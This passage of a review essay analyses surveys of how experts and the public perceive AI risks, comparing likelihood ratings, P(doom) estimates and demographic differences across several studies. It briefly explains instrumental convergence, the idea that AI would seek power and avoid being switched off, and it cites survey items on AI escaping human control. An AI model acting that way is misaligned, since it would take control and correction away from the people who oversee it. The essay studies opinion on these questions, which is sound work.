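In their main findings, McClain and colleagues compare only near-term concerns. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) also included long-term ones in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, judging how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true.

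Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, where a negative likelihood score means that people leaned towards "will not happen". These are some of the averages:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
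| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 27 | 51 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

Compared with the public, the experts considered all four long-term developments less likely and less risky, all three near-term harms more likely, and two of those harms riskier. Both groups ranked criminal misuse first. The public rated every long-term development as riskier than AI preferring certain groups of people, while the experts rated them all as less risky.

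Careless answers could explain some of the difference between the experts and the public. If some people answer at random, their group's average moves towards zero, the middle of the scale, and the public's likelihood ratings did bunch closer together than the experts'. But random answers can't move an average past zero. The experts leaned towards thinking that humans would keep control of AI and the public leaned the other way, so that disagreement seems real. The difference on consciousness is less certain, because both groups thought conscious AI was unlikely.

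The exact scores deserve little weight. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement. The public also rated AI being misused by criminals (−66) as worse than AI destroying humanity (−43), even though respondents were supposed to assume that each development came true. Almost nobody can believe that criminal misuse is worse than extinction, so some respondents may have been unable to take the extinction statement seriously enough to answer it as written.

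The wording probably widened the gap on bias. "Prefers certain groups of people" is vague, and someone who has never read about biased hiring software may not see why such a preference is a problem. When Pew asked Americans about bias in decisions made by AI, the public was as concerned as the experts.

The two groups also disagreed about AI surpassing humans, though more about whether it would be good than whether it would happen. Both leaned towards expecting AI to be "ahead of humans in its abilities" within ten years, with likelihood scores of 25 for experts and 30 for the public. But the experts on the whole saw this as good (+25), while the public saw it as bad (−15).

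Two surveys appear to conflict on jobs. Experts surveyed by Brauner and colleagues were more likely than the public to expect AI to destroy many jobs, while experts surveyed by Pew were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. These findings could both be true if experts expect new jobs to replace the old ones. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts leaned towards thinking that AI would create many jobs (16), while the public leaned strongly against it (−31). The experts' average rating for AI destroying many jobs was close to neutral.

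Brauner and colleagues modelled how people reached an overall judgement of AI. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts, but about twice as much for the public. So an expert and a member of the public who agreed about every benefit and risk could still disagree about whether AI was a good thing.

In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Some concerned people surely do misunderstand it, but Grace and colleagues didn't specify whose concerns they meant, and many AI researchers are concerned themselves.

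### Knowledge of AI safety and concern about it

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how experts' concern relates to what they have read. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

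The answers fell roughly into two outlooks. In one, AI is a controllable tool that its users can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, advanced AI is more like an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
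| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About 78% of the experts agreed with the last statement, but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk deserves some attention and already gets too much. The 78% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many experts are seriously worried.

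Safety researchers were also more open than the others to the idea that AI systems might have welfare, so experts can both fear AI and sympathize with it.

The least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from AI safety research. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. According to Field's abstract, 21% of experts had heard of it. But a table in the same paper implies that 37% knew at least a little about it, while the other 63% had at most heard of it. By either count, most of these experts knew very little about one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous.

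The link may exist because learning the arguments makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned seek out the arguments. Field leans towards the first explanation and recommends teaching researchers the basic concepts. But most of the safety researchers had joined a fellowship on AI safety, which people rarely do unless the subject already worries them.

The knowledge test also favours one side, because its terms come from a literature written largely by people who think advanced AI could be dangerous. People who know the terms are more likely than average to share that view, but learning the terms probably didn't persuade them. A test on the history of failed predictions about AI might have found that the best-informed people were the least worried. Field's results point slightly that way, because the most concerned participants were a little less familiar with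 standard machine-learning concepts than the others.

The experiments by Johanna and at Harvard give some support to the first interpretation, since arguments did raise people's concern. But those effects were immediate, and months of argument didn't persuade superforecasters to accept the experts' estimates. Both interpretations are probably true to some degree, with a few people becoming worried after encountering the arguments and then reading much more because they are worried.

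"More knowledge" can also mean different kinds of knowledge. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the same German public sample, suggests that better AI literacy might reduce the risks people perceive. Learning how a chatbot works could well calm somebody who imagines a robot uprising, but an engineer who builds chatbots could become alarmed after learning about instrumental convergence.

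### Background and experience among AI researchers

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in the much larger AI Impacts survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues mention both readings without choosing between them.

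One table in their paper makes the link look far stronger, but it is probably wrong. In it, 71% of the 1,113 researchers who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little. That is about 1,000 people across the two groups, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the remaining 970. Another table gives both groups a median of 5% on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The comparison between 9% and 5% comes from a different question and doesn't have this problem.

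Where researchers studied matters about as much as how much they had already thought about the subject. Those who had studied for their first degree in Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median chance of 10%, twice the figure for those who had studied in Europe or North America. But they were no more pessimistic on the broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They gave extremely bad outcomes the same 5% as everyone else, and extremely good outcomes 15%, compared with 10% among those who had studied in North America. They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier. They seem to expect larger and faster changes, both good and bad.

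Seniority made little difference. Among all respondents, 58% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% of those with more than 10,000. Time in the field mattered slightly more: the figure was 48% among people who had worked in their area for at least 20 years. They may have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, or they may find it harder to imagine their subject changing completely.

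Researchers in universities and in companies gave the same median of 5%. Karanam likewise found that about 3% in each group named existential risk as their main worry. But in Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

### How the choice of experts affects the result

No official list of AI experts exists, so each research team decides who counts as one. Pew didn't weight its experts' answers for this reason, and McClain and colleagues say the answers represent only the experts who responded.

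| Survey | Who counted as an expert | A headline it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading technical venues | 38% give extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance |
| London survey | Authors of recent AI papers, including social scientists and people who only apply AI | 3.4% name existential risk as their main worry |
| McClain and colleagues | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences, including ones on business and ethics | 56% expect AI to be good for the US |
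| Brauner and colleagues | Academics with at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience | Experts think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity |
| Field | People with machine-learning experience or publications, plus safety researchers | 78% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophe |

Some of these definitions of an expert are generous. Of Brauner and colleagues' 119 experts, 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, 51 described themselves as well informed, and 11 had only basic knowledge.

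Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite show an even wider range of expert views. In 2022, 36% of researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end".

Most of the differences between these results come from the questions, not the experts. A professor could be optimistic about AI and still consider a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Comparing groups who answered the same questionnaire better shows how much the choice of experts matters. In Bostrom and Müller's polls, for example, people from AGI conferences put the chance of existential catastrophe three times as high as the most cited AI authors did.

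Field's data also show how the mix of experts surveyed can change the result. Average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13 across the whole sample, just above neutral, and about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers. If half had been safety researchers and the other half academics, the average would have been about 2.4 and the headline would have been that experts reject the idea, even if no one's views had changed.

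Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, so leaving them out would be odd. But they are also the people most likely to have chosen their career because of that danger. Relying on them alone would be a mistake, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their judgement against. It is sensible to report their views separately, as Field does.

Excluding people who work at companies would probably affect extinction estimates less. In the AI Impacts survey, people in industry were only about 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median estimate matched the academics', so inviting more of them would have changed little.

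### Party, sex, age and experience with AI

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are about technology than in what worries them. In YouGov's technology survey of February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology ending the human race. Concern about misinformation was almost certainly much more common in both parties, since 84% of all respondents reported it.

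The parties were much further apart in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Near-term harms may divide the parties more than extinction does, or AI may have become more partisan over the summer. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In another September poll, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. That gap is nearly twice the one between the parties in the spring, although ideology isn't the same as party.

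Human control over AI is an exception. Democrats and Republicans rated it about equally important in AP-NORC's September poll, even though Democrats were far more likely to think AI was developing too fast. Republicans may care about human control but trust companies or the current government to maintain it.

Women are warier of AI than men are, among both experts and the public. In the survey McClain and colleagues describe, 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of men and 36% of women among the experts.

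Most expert samples are made up mainly of men, which makes experts look more optimistic. Judging from the published percentages, only about a quarter of Pew's experts were women. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive instead of 56%. That is still almost three times the public's figure, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public.

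Women are more wary of AI than men, but they may not be more worried about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, female researchers generally expected less extreme outcomes than men did, both good and bad. If the same is true of the public, women and men would rank their concerns slightly differently, with women more worried than men about everyday harms but not about extinction. So far the evidence comes from researchers, only about one in ten of whom were women.

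Age also seems to affect how people rank the risks. Younger Americans were more likely than older ones to expect AI to damage creative thinking. Existential risk also did slightly better as a campaign message among people aged 18 to 24 than in most other groups. But among people who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, younger ones were more likely to say other problems mattered more. Young people may find an AI catastrophe easier to imagine and still consider climate change more important.

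Studies have found different links between education and attitudes to AI. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and another in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more. These findings may be compatible, since education can mean studying politics or engineering. In the Sentience Institute's comparison of two American samples, the more educated one generally saw less risk, but it was also more familiar with AI and more liberal, so the effect of schooling is hard to isolate.

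Having worked in technology made little difference to people's concerns in YouGov's survey. When heavy users of AI are less worried than non-users, this is probably at least partly because people who dislike AI or worry about it most use it less.

Temperament may affect views of AI in all these groups. Brauner and colleagues mention research that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, among both Chinese and German participants. An anxious person would probably rate most harms on a list highly, which would raise the ratings overall without changing how the harms rank.

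### Evidence from outside the US and Europe

Most of these surveys cover Americans or Europeans, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) put the 71 statements about AI to 60 people in China and 52 in Germany. The Chinese participants gave their worst ratings to criminals misusing AI (−50), AI determining warfare (−33) and AI supervising their private lives (−25). All three are harms from people or governments using AI, which fits the usual order of concerns in the US and Europe.

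The ratings for AI consciousness are much harder to interpret. Chinese participants were close to neutral about it (−6), while German participants rated it as good (+33). However, the 1,100 Germans in Brauner and colleagues' survey rated the same idea at −37. This 70-point gap between two German samples suggests that the difference between Germany and China could easily be chance. If each person in the two-country comparison rated 15 statements, as in Brauner and colleagues' survey, only about a dozen people in each country rated AI consciousness.

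AI researchers with a first degree from an Asian university are a larger group, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction is higher, so fear of AI catastrophe may not be limited to the West. But many of them may have left Asia long ago, and researchers are not typical of the public anywhere.

The best evidence for India and Africa concerns general attitudes. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2021 survey by Kelley and colleagues of more than 10,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. People in the richer countries mostly expressed worry and futuristic expectations, while those in the developing countries were more enthusiastic about AI's potential. This suggests that people in India and Nigeria are less concerned overall, but it doesn't establish whether they worry more about misinformation or extinction.

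Existential risk was the least common main concern in Anthropic's worldwide interviews, but a worldwide total can hide large national differences. People who choose to use Claude are also unlikely to be typical of people in India or Nigeria. Nationality may matter less than it seems, though. A large 2025 cross-cultural study, cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that individual differences shaped views of AI more than culture did.
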